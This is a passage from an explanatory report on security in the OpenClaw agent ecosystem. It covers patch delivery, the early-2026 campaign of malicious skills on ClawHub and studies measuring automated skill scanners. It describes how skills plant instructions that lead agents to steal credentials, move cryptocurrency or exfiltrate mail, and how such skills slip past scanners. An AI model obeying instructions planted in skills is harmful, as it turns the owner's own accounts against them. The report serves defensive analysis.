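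An audit of OpenClaw goes out of date quickly because the code changes so often. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports more than 80,000 commits, or recorded changes to the code, by 26 August. That is an average of between 8,000 and 9,000 a month since the project began the previous November.

Outsiders propose changes through pull requests, which a maintainer has to accept before they become part of the code. According to GitHub, the maintainers were managing thousands of pull requests and issues (reports of problems or requests for changes). Some contributors had several hundred pull requests open at once, produced by automated systems that searched the code for anything to fix. Others copied people's pull requests to collect the badges that maintainers had used as a sign of trust.

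The maintainers responded by asking for better evidence. They value transcripts of a contributor's conversation with the coding agent and screenshots that prove somebody tested the change. They also use AI tools to review AI-written code, which is probably unavoidable at this volume. Steinberger says he doesn't care who wrote the code as long as the contributor has thought about the feature. That is the right requirement for permission checks, since a change can look fine by itself and still drop a restriction that another component relied on.

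Most of the maintainers have day jobs, according to OpenClaw. Of the seven whom GitHub interviewed, two work for the OpenClaw Foundation, Steinberger is at OpenAI, one is at the software company Red Hat, and the rest are at smaller firms. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has assigned full-time maintainers to security, stability and ClawHub, and NVIDIA has contributed engineering time. OpenAI provides access to its models and a tool that looks for security flaws. Steinberger used to publish releases alone, but by spring he shared the job with one Foundation employee.

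OpenClaw is better off than most volunteer projects, but much of its security work depends on companies that have their own products to maintain and could move their engineers to other work.

It is unclear whether OpenClaw pays outsiders for finding flaws, a practice known as a bug bounty. In his post on the subject, Steinberger mentions no bounty for OpenClaw and argues only that researchers who supply a fix deserve more credit than those who file an alarming report. He points to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which ended its bounty in January after a flood of plausible reports that identified no real flaws. A bounty might attract more skilled researchers to OpenClaw, but it would also encourage people to send more reports when the maintainers already can't keep up.

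Patch the Planet partly addresses this problem by supplying patches with its reports, but it still finds flaws much faster than projects can fix them. Across 72 codebases, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues and written patches for 679, of which maintainers had accepted 472. OpenClaw's developers did well by comparison, since they fixed everything that needed fixing.

### Getting the repair onto people's machines

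Fixes to ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, reach all users at once because they are made on its servers. One of the September entries on stack.watch described a flaw that let people who had published a skill for an organisation transfer or delete it after losing their rights there. The developers deployed the fix on 11 September, and users did not need to do anything.

An early flaw in OpenClaw itself, listed as CVE-2026-25253 in a public catalogue of security flaws, could expose the token that gives access to a gateway, and with it control of the agent. Researchers at the security company DepthFirst found it in late January 2026, and the developers released a fix on 29 January. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) warned the university's users about it on 4 February. The fix protected only operators who installed it, and those whose tokens had already leaked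 also had to replace them, because the update did not invalidate copied tokens.

In February the security company Oasis Security reported that a hostile website could take over an agent on a visitor's laptop, even if the gateway had a password and accepted only local connections. The gateway trusted connections from its own machine too readily, much as it had when operators put it behind a proxy. According to The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026), the developers published a fix in less than 24 hours, which users then had to install.

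Nobody seems to have measured how long that takes. The best evidence is still SecurityScorecard's February scan, which found thousands of exposed gateways running versions older than the January fixes. An internet scan can't detect an agent on a home laptop behind a router, so this one missed the laptops Oasis was worried about.

Operators may have sensible reasons to delay updating. Updates can break a working agent, and the developers admitted to a "rough week" around two releases in late April. They have since worked on making updates less disruptive and on the long-term release channel. Some fixes also remove things people liked. Steinberger says the developers accepted a few such losses for ordinary users to protect shared deployments. GitHub reports that tighter limits on the agent's workspace drew complaints.

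Security advice can itself delay updates. Attackers had compromised several packages in the npm registry in late 2025, so the University of Toronto's notice recommended turning off automatic downloads from npm and reviewing each package before applying it. OpenClaw is usually installed from npm. A university with a security team can review an update the same day, but someone running an agent at home may turn off the downloads and never review the updates.

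Alex Polyakov, who founded the security company Adversa AI, has given up hoping that repeated warnings will solve the problem, according to SecurityWeek (2026). He developed SecureClaw, a free tool that examines an operator's installation. It may well help those who use it, but people who hear about it and install it are probably installing their updates too.

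## ClawHub and the malicious skills of early 2026

Even a fully updated gateway will run a malicious skill, because the owner chose to install it and the agent has permission to carry out the skill's instructions. In January 2026, almost anyone could publish a skill on ClawHub, and attackers published hundreds of malicious ones within a few days.

### From the author to the running agent

A skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file, in which its author writes a name, a short description and instructions in ordinary prose. According to OpenClaw's *Skill format*, the folder can also hold most other kinds of file, up to 50 megabytes in all. One command uploads the folder to ClawHub.

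Users find skills on ClawHub by searching or by browsing categories such as productivity and finance. They can see each skill's publisher, download count and number of stars. Authors write their own topic labels, but ClawHub rejects "official", "verified", "trusted" and similar words.

Installation also takes one command. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, as of July 2026, the command copies the folder into the agent's workspace or into a shared folder that every agent on the machine can use. Operators can restrict each agent to a list of visible skills, but by default an agent sees all of them.

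When a session starts, OpenClaw checks which skills can work on the machine, for instance whether the programs they need are present. It then adds each skill's name, description and location to the text the model reads. If a skill seems to fit the task, the model opens the full SKILL.md, which puts the author's instructions in the model's context alongside the user's request. OpenClaw also watches for changes to these files and refreshes its list during a session, so an owner who read a skill carefully in March may be running different instructions after an update in April.

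The model then follows the instructions by calling tools with the agent's own authority. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing isolates a skill's logic from that authority. If the agent is logged in to its owner's e-mail, it can send messages on a skill's instructions as well as the owner's, and the mail service can't distinguish between the two.

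### How a skill differs from an ordinary package

People have installed strangers' code from registries such as npm for years, and attackers have abused those registries too. Unit 42 argues that skills are a different kind of threat because language runtimes and containers often restrict conventional malware. This probably overstates the contrast, because a package installed directly on a laptop usually runs with all the user's permissions, much as an agent does.

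A clearer difference is that the harmful part of a skill can be plain language. Unit 42 describes a skill whose instructions led agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the skill operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token cheaply before the agents received any, and sell it once outsiders mistook the agents' activity for real demand. A scanner looking for malicious code would have found little in this skill.

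Declared permissions also work differently from those on a phone, where the operating system stops an app from using the camera without permission. A skill's author can declare the programs, configuration files and environment variables (named settings that often hold account keys) that the skill needs. ClawHub flags mismatches between the declaration and the skill's contents, and OpenClaw checks that the required items exist before it loads the skill. Neither check restricts access, so a skill that declares nothing gets the same access as one that declares everything.

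If an operator stores an account key for one skill, OpenClaw places it in the environment of the host process for the whole agent run, whichever skills the model uses. Another skill in the same run could probably access the key.

### A calendar skill

Suppose Marta, whose agent runs with the default settings, installs a skill that copies school dates into her calendar.

| | What the skill needs | What it declares | What it can reach through the agent |
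|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Her calendar | One calendar key | Her calendar, her e-mail and the accounts open in the agent's browser |
| Files | None | None | Any file her user account can open |
| Commands | One program that contacts the calendar service | That program | Any command, without an approval prompt |
| Network | The calendar service | Nothing, as the format has no field for it | Any site |

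If the skill's author is honest and careful, the last column makes no difference. A dishonest author could add an instruction to find bank statements in Marta's mail and send them elsewhere. The model might refuse, but probably nothing else in her set-up would stop the theft. An honest but careless author could write an instruction to remove duplicate events that leads the agent to delete half of Marta's appointments.

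Marta could remove the skill from the agent's list of permitted skills, but OpenClaw warns that this list is "not a host shell authorization boundary". An agent that can run commands may still be able to open the skill's folder and read its instructions.

The sandbox would help more, since it would keep the skill away from Marta's files. But the standard sandbox has no network connection, and OpenClaw doesn't pass skills' keys into it, so the calendar skill would stop working. Marta would have to open the network and supply the key another way, and the agent could then contact other sites too. Limiting the agent to one calendar requires a check outside it, the approach NanoClaw's developers chose.

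### What happened in January and February

ClawHub's only restriction on publishers was that they needed a GitHub account at least a week old, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. An attacker could meet this requirement by opening an account and waiting a week.

Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. A few more followed over the next two days. On 31 January seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account.

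The security company Koi disclosed the campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, on 1 February. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had been using an OpenClaw agent called Alex, which regularly installed skills from ClawHub, and he and the agent audited every skill in the registry. Koi (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills were malicious and that 335 of those apparently belonged to ClawHavoc. The report is written as if by Alex, but Yomtov checked each finding himself. The Hacker News (2026) reported that another group, OpenSourceMalware, had flagged the same campaign.

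Most of the skills led people to run a separate program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs and the keys developers use to log in to servers. Two opened a connection that let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Another stole the file where OpenClaw kept its keys for paid AI services.

VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service owned by Google, warned on 2 February that without a sandbox, the damage from a malicious skill could extend to practically the whole system. *ClawdPwned*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adds credit card theft and large-scale manipulation of social media to the possible harms.

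By 3 February the project had removed many of the skills by hand, but two days later Antiy found 60 from a single publisher still available, with 14,285 downloads in total.

### Why the counts differ

Researchers published several counts of malicious skills, and news reports often repeated them without saying what they covered. Antiy counted every malicious package that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including deleted ones. Koi updated its count in mid-February, after the registry had more than tripled in size. Unit 42 cites an early estimate by the security company Bitdefender. In June, OpenClaw published the results of its own scans.

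| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Malicious | Out of | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 (12%) | 2,857 skills | Audit of the whole registry, with a person checking each finding |
| Bitdefender | Early February | About 17% | The skills it analysed from the first few weeks | Unit 42 gives only the share |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | No comparable total; 3,498 skills remained after the removals | Every malicious package found in the registry's history |
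| Koi | 16 February | 824 (under 8%) | More than 10,700 skills | Continued scanning, apparently including the first 341 |
| OpenClaw | 1 June | 206 (0.3%) | 67,453 skills, latest public version of each | Verdicts from its own automated review |

Koi's first count is the best guide to what a user would have found at the start of February, because it covered the whole registry at one moment. In the next two weeks the number of malicious skills rose, but their share fell because the registry grew faster. Antiy's higher total doesn't contradict Koi's, since the two companies counted different things.

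The June share is far lower, but it covers a registry that the maintainers had already cleaned, and it leaves out anything their scanners missed.

Antiy found that two accounts had published 1,067 of the 1,184 packages, or 90 percent, so a simple limit on how many packages a new publisher could upload might have prevented most of the campaign. It would at least have forced the attackers to create many more accounts and let them age.

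None of these totals measures how many people lost passwords or money. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one person can download a skill repeatedly and publishers can inflate the count with scripts. Koi, Antiy and Palo Alto Networks also have a commercial interest in the threat because they sell products that protect against such skills, although the maintainers' removals confirm that the problem was real.

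### User reports, then VirusTotal

Steinberger's first new safeguard was a button for reporting skills. Any signed-in user could have up to 20 active reports, and ClawHub automatically hid a skill after about three people had reported it. Moderators could then restore the skill, delete it or ban its publisher.

This measure was quick to build and used the knowledge of people who had looked at a skill closely. But somebody had to notice the problem, and a program that quietly copies passwords leaves few signs for its victims to see. A few people acting together could also hide an honest competitor's skill until a moderator intervened. Antiy judged the measure necessary but far from sufficient, and called for automated analysis and a dedicated response team.

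Within days, on 7 February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that the announcement carried the names of Steinberger, O'Reilly and VirusTotal's Bernardo Quintero.

ClawHub first packed the skill into a single archive with details of its publisher and version history. It then computed a hash, a short string derived from the archive's contents, and searched for it in VirusTotal's database. Identical archives always have the same hash, so ClawHub could reuse an earlier verdict if it found a match. But changing a single character changes the hash. Because the archive included the publisher's details, even an exact copy of a known malicious skill would have had a new hash if someone uploaded it from another account.

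If VirusTotal had no match or no AI analysis on file, ClawHub uploaded the whole archive to it. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model, then read SKILL.md and the files it referred to. It looked for code that downloaded other programs, used sensitive data or contacted outside services, and for instructions that could lead an agent to act unsafely.

ClawHub automatically approved skills the scan rated benign, put warnings on those rated suspicious but left them available, and blocked downloads of those rated malicious. The scan ran after publication, so people could apparently install a skill before it was rated.

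VirusTotal also rescanned all active skills every day. A rescan can catch malware that nobody had identified at the time of an earlier scan, but it can't examine material that a skill fetches each time it runs. Unit 42 found a financial advice skill that loaded its recommendations from the publisher's website, including links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the advice at any time without altering the skill.

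The maintainers called the scanning "not a silver bullet" and wrote that a skill using natural language to misdirect an agent would not trigger a virus signature. Code Insight partly closed that gap because it analyzed a skill's instructions as well as its code, but the maintainers still told users that a clean scan did not make a skill safe. They also advised users to review the permissions a skill requests. This can expose a skill that requests more access than it needs, but it does not protect against one that uses access it never requested.

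Unit 42 examined ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that the scanning had not blocked. Two installed password-stealing programs on Macs, and ClawHub had marked one of the two as having passed its audit. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't state how many skills it examined, so these cases show that attacks were getting through but not how often.

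### ClawHub's current rules

On 1 June OpenClaw announced that every new skill would go through a pre-publication check developed partly with NVIDIA. An AI agent reads the results of several scanners and decides whether the skill is clean, suspicious or malicious. Each published skill also gets a Skill Card, which summarises who published it, where it came from and what it can do. ClawHub verifies these details itself instead of copying the author's description.

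According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, as it stood in late November, ClawHub now first confirms that the uploader has the right to publish under the chosen name. The new release then stays out of search and can't be installed until the security checks pass. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time, ClawHub doesn't publish the release. In February, by contrast, a skill went public unless a scan found a reason to block it.

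VirusTotal now has a smaller part in this, if any. OpenClaw first reduced VirusTotal's results to "telemetry" that could not replace ClawHub's own analysis. By late November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* no longer listed VirusTotal among the audits for a skill. The audits it listed came from NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G and ClawHub's own reviewer, ClawScan.

The main test in these audits is whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent. A calendar skill that also reads e-mail should fail unless its author discloses and justifies the extra access. A powerful skill, such as one that manages a company's servers, can still pass. ClawHub therefore gives each skill a risk level, based on how much it could do, as well as an audit status. This is sensible because a user may want to avoid a high-risk skill even if it does only what it discloses. The maintainers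 still say that an audit is no guarantee.

OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans misleading descriptions, undeclared requests for secret keys, and installation commands that users can't easily review. It also bans flooding the registry with near-identical skills, inflating download counts, and opening new accounts to escape a ban. The two accounts behind most of the early malicious packages would probably have broken the flooding rule, whatever their skills contained.

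Users can still report a skill, and moderators can hide it while they investigate. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub also checks publishers for abuse every day. A publisher who crosses the threshold for a possible ban can receive an automatic warning. If they are still over the threshold after the deadline, ClawHub may act against the account without waiting for a person to decide. The maintainers don't promise a warning for obvious abuse.

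An author whose release has been blocked as malicious can download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. Authors who think the scanner was wrong can request another scan, an option OpenClaw already offered in May. Anyone who can't sign in because of a ban can appeal through a separate form. These routes are reasonable, but the moderation rules set no deadline for answering an appeal, so an honest author could be locked out for some time.

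The rules don't make ClawHub responsible for the quality of other people's skills. If a legitimate skill has a security flaw, users have to report it to the author, and ClawHub will not fix it.

### Open publishing or review first

The best argument for reviewing skills before publication is that removing a malicious skill comes too late for anyone who has already installed it. The skill can copy a folder of passwords in seconds. After ClawHub deletes it, the attacker still has the passwords, and anything the skill installed may still be on the machine. Most of the 386 skills published on 31 January came from one account, so a reviewer checking the first few uploads from each new publisher might well have stopped the campaign that day.

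Antiy compares ClawHub with phone app stores, whose operators check apps before listing them and also use automated analysis, staff spot checks and user reports. Malicious apps still get through, but attackers have to do more work for each one. Antiy complains that every new kind of marketplace repeats the mistakes of earlier ones.

The best argument for open publishing is that nobody could read every skill. Koi, which exposed the campaign, concluded that manual review can't keep up once a registry has more than 2,000 skills. By June ClawHub was scanning thousands of new releases a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing 2,000 releases a day would take about 330 hours of work daily, or more than 40 full-time reviewers. ClawHub doesn't allow paid skills, so it couldn't pay them from sales commissions.

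Delay also harms honest people, because an author who finds a dangerous mistake in a popular skill can't publish the correction at once. OpenClaw installs skills from Git repositories too, so authors who dislike the queue can send users there instead. A registry that is too strict could therefore push people towards sources that nobody checks.

npm offers another kind of check. In May 2026 GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced an option that holds a new release in a queue until one of the package's maintainers approves it. This protects a package whose author is honest but whose account or automated publishing system has fallen into an attacker's hands. It would have done little against the ClawHub campaign, where the attackers were the authors and could simply have approved their own skills.

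Anyone can still publish on ClawHub without asking a person for permission, but a program now has to approve the release first. The wait is normally short, with a default limit of 30 minutes in ClawHub's automated publishing workflow. Given such a short delay, the case for returning to February's practice of publishing skills before scanning them is weak.

The registry depends heavily on its automated scanners, and on attackers not learning to get past them. Human reviewers could still help if they looked only at new publishers and at skills that request unusually broad access. A calendar skill from an author with a long record could be published as soon as it passes the automated checks, while a first upload that requests e-mail, files and payment details could wait for a person to read it.

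## How well automated scanners review skills

ClawHub now relies on automated scanners to decide which skills it publishes. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared the verdicts of three scanners used on ClawHub with those of two people who had read the same skills. Even the best scanner missed about 39 percent of the skills that the two people thought needed a closer look.

Xiong and Zhang, of Monash University, took three snapshots of the registry in 2026. They used those from March and 22 June to measure its growth, and one from 14 July to see which of the June skills were still listed. They ran a text detector over the June skills to look for twelve kinds of privileged action, such as running commands or using stored passwords. Two people then judged a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output.

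The June crawl overwrote most of the March snapshot's records, so the researchers reconstructed part of the snapshot from an archived copy of the registry's files and the creation dates of skills listed in June. They tried four definitions of a distinct skill, and all four gave a growth rate of about 95 percent.

### A registry that doubled in three months

ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in the 91 days between the March and June snapshots, a gain of about 350 a day after removals. Publishers had created 63 percent of the June listings in March and April. Between the June and July snapshots, net growth slowed to about 130 listings a day.

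Reviewers can't read every skill, but they could start with the most popular ones. The top tenth, about 6,500 skills, accounted for 46.93 percent of the 62 million recorded downloads, while half of all skills had 515 or fewer downloads each. However, a new malicious skill starts with no downloads, so reviewers wouldn't get to it until many people had already downloaded it.

### Why popularity is an unstable signal

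Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven simple facts about a skill could predict if it would still be listed at the next snapshot. These included its number of downloads, whether it had any stars, how many versions it had and whether it contained scripts.

The link between downloads and staying listed depended on which skills were compared. In the March data, skills that stayed listed tended to have fewer downloads than skills that disappeared. In the June data they tended to have more, and in a random pair of one skill that stayed and one that disappeared, the one that stayed had more downloads about 60 percent of the time. Among June skills created before the March cut-off, that figure was about 32 percent.

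Age explains part of this. Older skills have had longer to collect downloads, and they were also less likely to disappear. By July, 1.5 percent of the skills from before the cut-off had gone, compared with 3.3 percent of the newer ones. Among the older skills alone, none of the seven features was associated with staying listed.

Staying listed is a poor measure of safety, since publishers withdraw harmless skills and a malicious skill can stay up for months if nobody notices it. The study therefore leaves open whether popular skills are safer. But the March pattern had reversed in June, so a registry rule based on it would no longer have matched the data. If ClawHub used downloads to decide which skills to trust, publishers would also have more reason to inflate them.

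### Powerful skills with no public feedback

Users could in principle make up for the shortage of reviewers, but few leave feedback. In June, 77.86 percent of listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72 percent had a comment. ClawHub could show an owner and an automated review status for nearly every skill, but most skills had no public sign that another person had looked at their contents.

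The detector checked these skills for evidence of privileged actions: reading and writing files, running shell commands and other code, accessing the network, using credentials, controlling browsers and other programs, persistence (arranging to keep running later), destructive actions, affecting outside services, and gaining higher privileges. For each action, it looked first for a declaration in the skill's header and then for typical wording in the text. Of the 64,324 skills it could read, 85.06 percent showed evidence of at least one privileged action, and a quarter showed evidence of four or more. Shell commands and network access each appeared in more than half, and destructive actions in 1.61 percent.

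These figures probably overstate what the skills do. The detector treats a web address as evidence of network access, so it could flag a skill that only links to its own documentation. Xiong and Zhang have not yet checked the detector against human judgements.

Only 450 of the detector's 153,986 matches came from declarations in a header, and the rest came from the text. Authors rarely declare what a skill can do in a form that software can check, so a reviewer has to read the instructions to find out.

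Skills with at least one comment showed slightly more kinds of privileged action (2.9 on average) than skills with neither stars nor comments (2.3), so a lack of feedback isn't a warning sign in itself.

### How often the scanners are right

The June data included verdicts from three scanners: one based on a language model, one that used static analysis, and VirusTotal, which ClawHub had used since February. Static analysis searches a skill's text and code for suspicious patterns without running anything. All three scanners gave a usable verdict on 61,990 listings. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446, so they disagreed on 23,702 listings, or 38 percent.

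Xiong and Zhang used human judgments to determine which verdicts were right. Two judges, with seven and five years of experience in software security, each reviewed all 180 skills alone, then discussed the cases where they differed. They flagged a skill if they found a definite concern that called for human review, such as one about privacy or money. They did not flag a skill for sensitive access alone if it had a clear purpose, disclosed what it did and had adequate safeguards. In the end, they flagged 69 skills and cleared 111.

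The researchers then calculated three rates for each scanner. Sensitivity is the share of skills deserving a flag that the scanner flags. Specificity is the share of skills not deserving a flag that the scanner doesn't flag. Precision is the share of flagged skills that deserve a flag.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% (53–70) | 81.28% (76–87) | 67.40% (56–78) |
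| Static analysis | 21.67% (17–27) | 95.38% (92–99) | 74.84% (57–92) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19–31) | 84.54% (81–88) | 50.74% (39–63) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals. The sample came from a pool of 276 skills, and the researchers weighted each case by how many skills in the pool it represented.

The language-model scanner catches the most skills that need review, but it also flags almost one in five of those that don't. Static analysis wrongly flags few skills but misses nearly four in five of those that need review. VirusTotal does badly, though the comparison is a little unfair because it looks mainly for known malware, while the two judges considered a much wider range of concerns.

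A clean result from all three scanners was also unreliable. Of the weighted cases that no scanner flagged, 24.16 percent still deserved a flag, or about 37 of the 154 such skills in the pool.

The published rates also imply that combining all three scanners would have helped little. If ClawHub had sent every skill with at least one flag to a reviewer, it would have caught about 65 percent of the skills that deserved review, compared with 61 percent for the language-model scanner alone. The share of acceptable skills wrongly flagged would have risen from 19 to 31 percent.

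These findings come from a small and unusual pool of skills. A skill was eligible only if its latest version matched, file for file, a copy archived on 20 March. This excluded every skill published or updated later and left 276 of 61,990. The study covers one registry, and ClawHub has since changed its scanners, so the rates describe the June system better than the present one.

In *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a flag means that a skill needs review, not that it is malicious. The paper gives the example of a skill that controls a Roku television device, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. ClawHub's automated review rated it suspicious because it could also take commands through Telegram, which it did not properly disclose. The skill was genuine, but an owner would want to know about the Telegram commands before installing it.

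### A worked example with 1,000 skills

Suppose ClawHub receives 1,000 new skills and 50 of them deserve a flag (both numbers are hypothetical). The language-model scanner's measured rates would give the following result.

| | Deserve a flag | Do not deserve one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 31 | 178 | 209 |
| Not flagged | 19 | 772 | 791 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

If 50 of 1,000 skills deserve a flag, the scanner catches 61.06 percent of them, or about 31. Its specificity is 81.28 percent, so it also wrongly flags 18.72 percent of the other 950, or about 178. Only about 15 percent of its flags are then correct, compared with 67 percent in the study. Precision is lower here because only 5 percent of the skills deserve a flag, while the published rates imply that about 39 percent did in the study's pool.

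The scanner still saves human reviewers a lot of work. At ten minutes per skill, reading the 209 flagged skills takes about 35 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. But roughly six of every seven flagged skills will be acceptable. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from their tools, and reviewers who see this many false alarms might well do the same.

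False flags also harm publishers. Many lead only to a warning on the skill's page, but according to OpenClaw, some severe findings can put a publisher on a moderation hold. ClawHub may then hide the listing or the publisher's future releases until someone has reviewed the case.

The 19 missed skills are a different problem, because reviewers read only the skills the scanner flags. They could also read a random sample of the 791 unflagged skills. A sample of 100 would contain only two or three that deserve a flag, but over time, repeated sampling would show how much the scanner misses.

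Static analysis would give the reviewers a much shorter list. At its measured rates, it would flag 55 skills, 11 of them correctly, and miss 39 others that it should have flagged.

Nobody knows how many skills in the whole registry should be flagged. If the share were 39 percent, as in the study's pool, then among 1,000 skills the language-model scanner would catch about 238 of the 390 that should be flagged, miss 152 and wrongly flag 114, so the misses would be a bigger worry than the false alarms.

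As of June, the language-model scanner had rated 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious. Reading all of them at ten minutes each would take one person about two years of full-time work, and the project's maintainers were already struggling with the reports they had.

### Public records that disappeared

Two of the sources that Xiong and Zhang relied on became unavailable while they were working. One was the public GitHub repository that held ClawHub's published skill files. It became inaccessible between the March and June snapshots and was still inaccessible on 19 July. Xiong and Zhang had kept a copy from 20 March.

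User comments also became unavailable. The researchers could download them in March, but ClawHub later stopped displaying them or supplying them to outside programs. By June, only the number of comments on each skill was left.

The missing repository probably seriously weakened the audit, because the researchers could check a scanner's verdict fairly only if they had the exact files it referred to. A newer archive would probably have given them far more than 276 eligible skills. Without one, outsiders also have trouble finding out what a deleted skill contained. The missing comments might have included warnings from users.

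Xiong and Zhang give no reason for the withdrawal. It may have been justified, because an archive of published skills also preserves the malicious ones for anyone to copy. A registry could address that risk by giving researchers access on request.

Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, have since released a dataset of 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May, with each scanner's results. But it includes only the latest version of each skill, and the team removed passwords and other private material, so outsiders can't repeat every scan exactly. The team knew that people had confirmed some skills as malicious, but left those labels out of the first release.

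OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) is a free tool that runs several scanners on a skill, has another program judge their results, and compares performance on public benchmarks. It makes it fairly easy to test scanners on current skills, but it can't recover the files on which ClawHub based a decision in April.

### What other tests found

Most other studies in 2026 tested only whether scanners could separate malicious skills from harmless ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, generated 3,214 malicious skills and checked in a sandbox that each one worked. They added 703 that attackers had published, a few more from existing test sets, and 4,000 harmless skills. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, used 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports a test with 80 malicious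 and 60 harmless skills, and *SkillSentry* (2026) introduces a new scanner and compares it with existing ones.

All four tested a scanner made by the technology company Cisco, in a version that uses a language model.

| Test of Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 88–95%, depending on the model | 17–18% |
| Guo and colleagues | 93% | 37% |
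| *SkillSentry* | 97% | 54% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 85% | 67% |

The scanner catches most malicious skills in all the tests, but how often it wrongly flags harmless ones varies enormously. Much of this variation probably comes from which harmless skills each test includes. Guo and colleagues explain that many harmless skills install programs, run commands or ask for access keys, as malicious skills do. A scanner will look worse on a test with many such skills than on a test full of simple ones.

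Without a language model, the same scanner flags far fewer skills. Guo and colleagues found that it caught 36 percent of malicious skills and flagged about 10 percent of harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) used skills from unfamiliar sources, and a version without a language model caught only 2.5 percent of the malicious ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 95.6 percent in the same test but flagged 62.4 percent of the harmless skills.

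A scanner's measured detection rate depends just as much on which malicious skills it is tested on. VirusTotal caught 21.6 percent of all the malicious skills in Guo and colleagues' collection but 87.9 percent of the 703 real ones. Two accounts had published 81 percent of those 703, and most of them delivered malware through a fake required program, which VirusTotal almost always recognised. It caught only 9 percent of the real skills designed to steal credentials. VirusTotal therefore worked quite well against the attackers of early 2026, but it would be much less useful against someone who writes the attack as plain instructions.

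Yang and colleagues also tested programs that ClawHub uses. ClawHub's own static engine, which they rebuilt from the published source code, never blocked a harmless skill but caught only 7.4 percent of the malicious ones. With a language model, NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught 69 to 94 percent and Tencent's A.I.G 80 to 88 percent, depending on the model. They tested each program alone, but ClawHub's reviewer, ClawScan, reads the scanners' findings together with the skill before it gives a verdict, so the registry may do better than any one program.

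In 64 to 90 percent of the attacks they missed, the language-model scanners found the harmful part but rated it too low or dismissed it, according to Yang and colleagues. One scanner let skills through because the folder contained no executable code, although the instructions told people to run a script from elsewhere, which is much the same trick the February attackers used.

False alarms often came from ordinary use of passwords and settings. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the company that had issued it, which is the normal way to log in to such a service. Yang and colleagues rewrote one scanner's instructions to correct such mistakes, and its overall score improved in eight of nine tests.

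They also found that a scanner can give different verdicts on the same skill. Across three identical runs on one collection of real skills, A.I.G's verdicts varied for 64 percent of the skills and SkillSpector's for 57 percent. The researchers used a fairly small model for this test, so ClawHub's results may be steadier. But an author whose release fails can ask ClawHub for another scan, and unstable verdicts would give an attacker a decent chance of getting through on the second or third try.

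### Scanning as one layer among several

Koc and colleagues take a hopeful view of the scanners' disagreements. In their data, 81.9 percent of the flagged skills were flagged by only one of three scanners, and they think this is because each scanner examines something different. VirusTotal checks the files for malware, while SkillSpector checks a skill's instructions and the access it requests. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's review had rated malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. A registry that dropped either scanner would lose coverage that the other can't replace.

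This argument is weaker because the malicious ratings came from an OpenAI model that had seen the scanners' results. Xiong and Zhang object that scanners can also disagree because they are wrong, so little overlap doesn't prove that they complement one another. Their own figures support this, since two extra scanners added only about four percentage points to what the language-model scanner caught. The case for combining scanners is better for malware alone, because Guo and colleagues independently confirmed that VirusTotal is strong on malware and weak on other threats.

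Both teams still want scanning to be one layer among several, and their argument for this is stronger. All three scanners check a skill before anyone uses it, so none can fully observe what an agent will do with the instructions on a particular machine, with particular accounts and a particular model.

Scanners can also run a skill in a test environment and watch what it does. *SkillSentry* does this in an artificial environment, and on one benchmark it caught 96 percent of harmful skills and flagged only about 4 percent of harmless ones. Its developers ran the test themselves, so others should repeat it, but the approach makes sense because a program that sends a key to its own service behaves differently from one that sends it to a stranger. Koc and colleagues consider such testing the most accurate signal for assessing risk, but too expensive to apply easily to a whole registry. ClawHub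 could reserve it for skills that ask for a lot of access, though a skill that behaves well during the test and loads new instructions later would still get through.

Human review is another layer, and Xiong and Zhang suggest using scanner results to rank skills for reviewers once someone has checked how accurate those results are. They also want registries to mark a skill as unresolved, rather than clean, when a scanner can't read it. ClawHub is stricter in at least one case. A.I.G can't inspect compiled Python files, so OpenClaw rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes the problem.

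The last layer of protection is on the owner's machine. If Marta's agent can't open her bank statements, a calendar skill that tries to read them will fail even if every scanner passed it. Such limits make it less serious when scanners miss a harmful skill, as current evidence suggests they sometimes will.

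## Permission prompts and the deleted inbox

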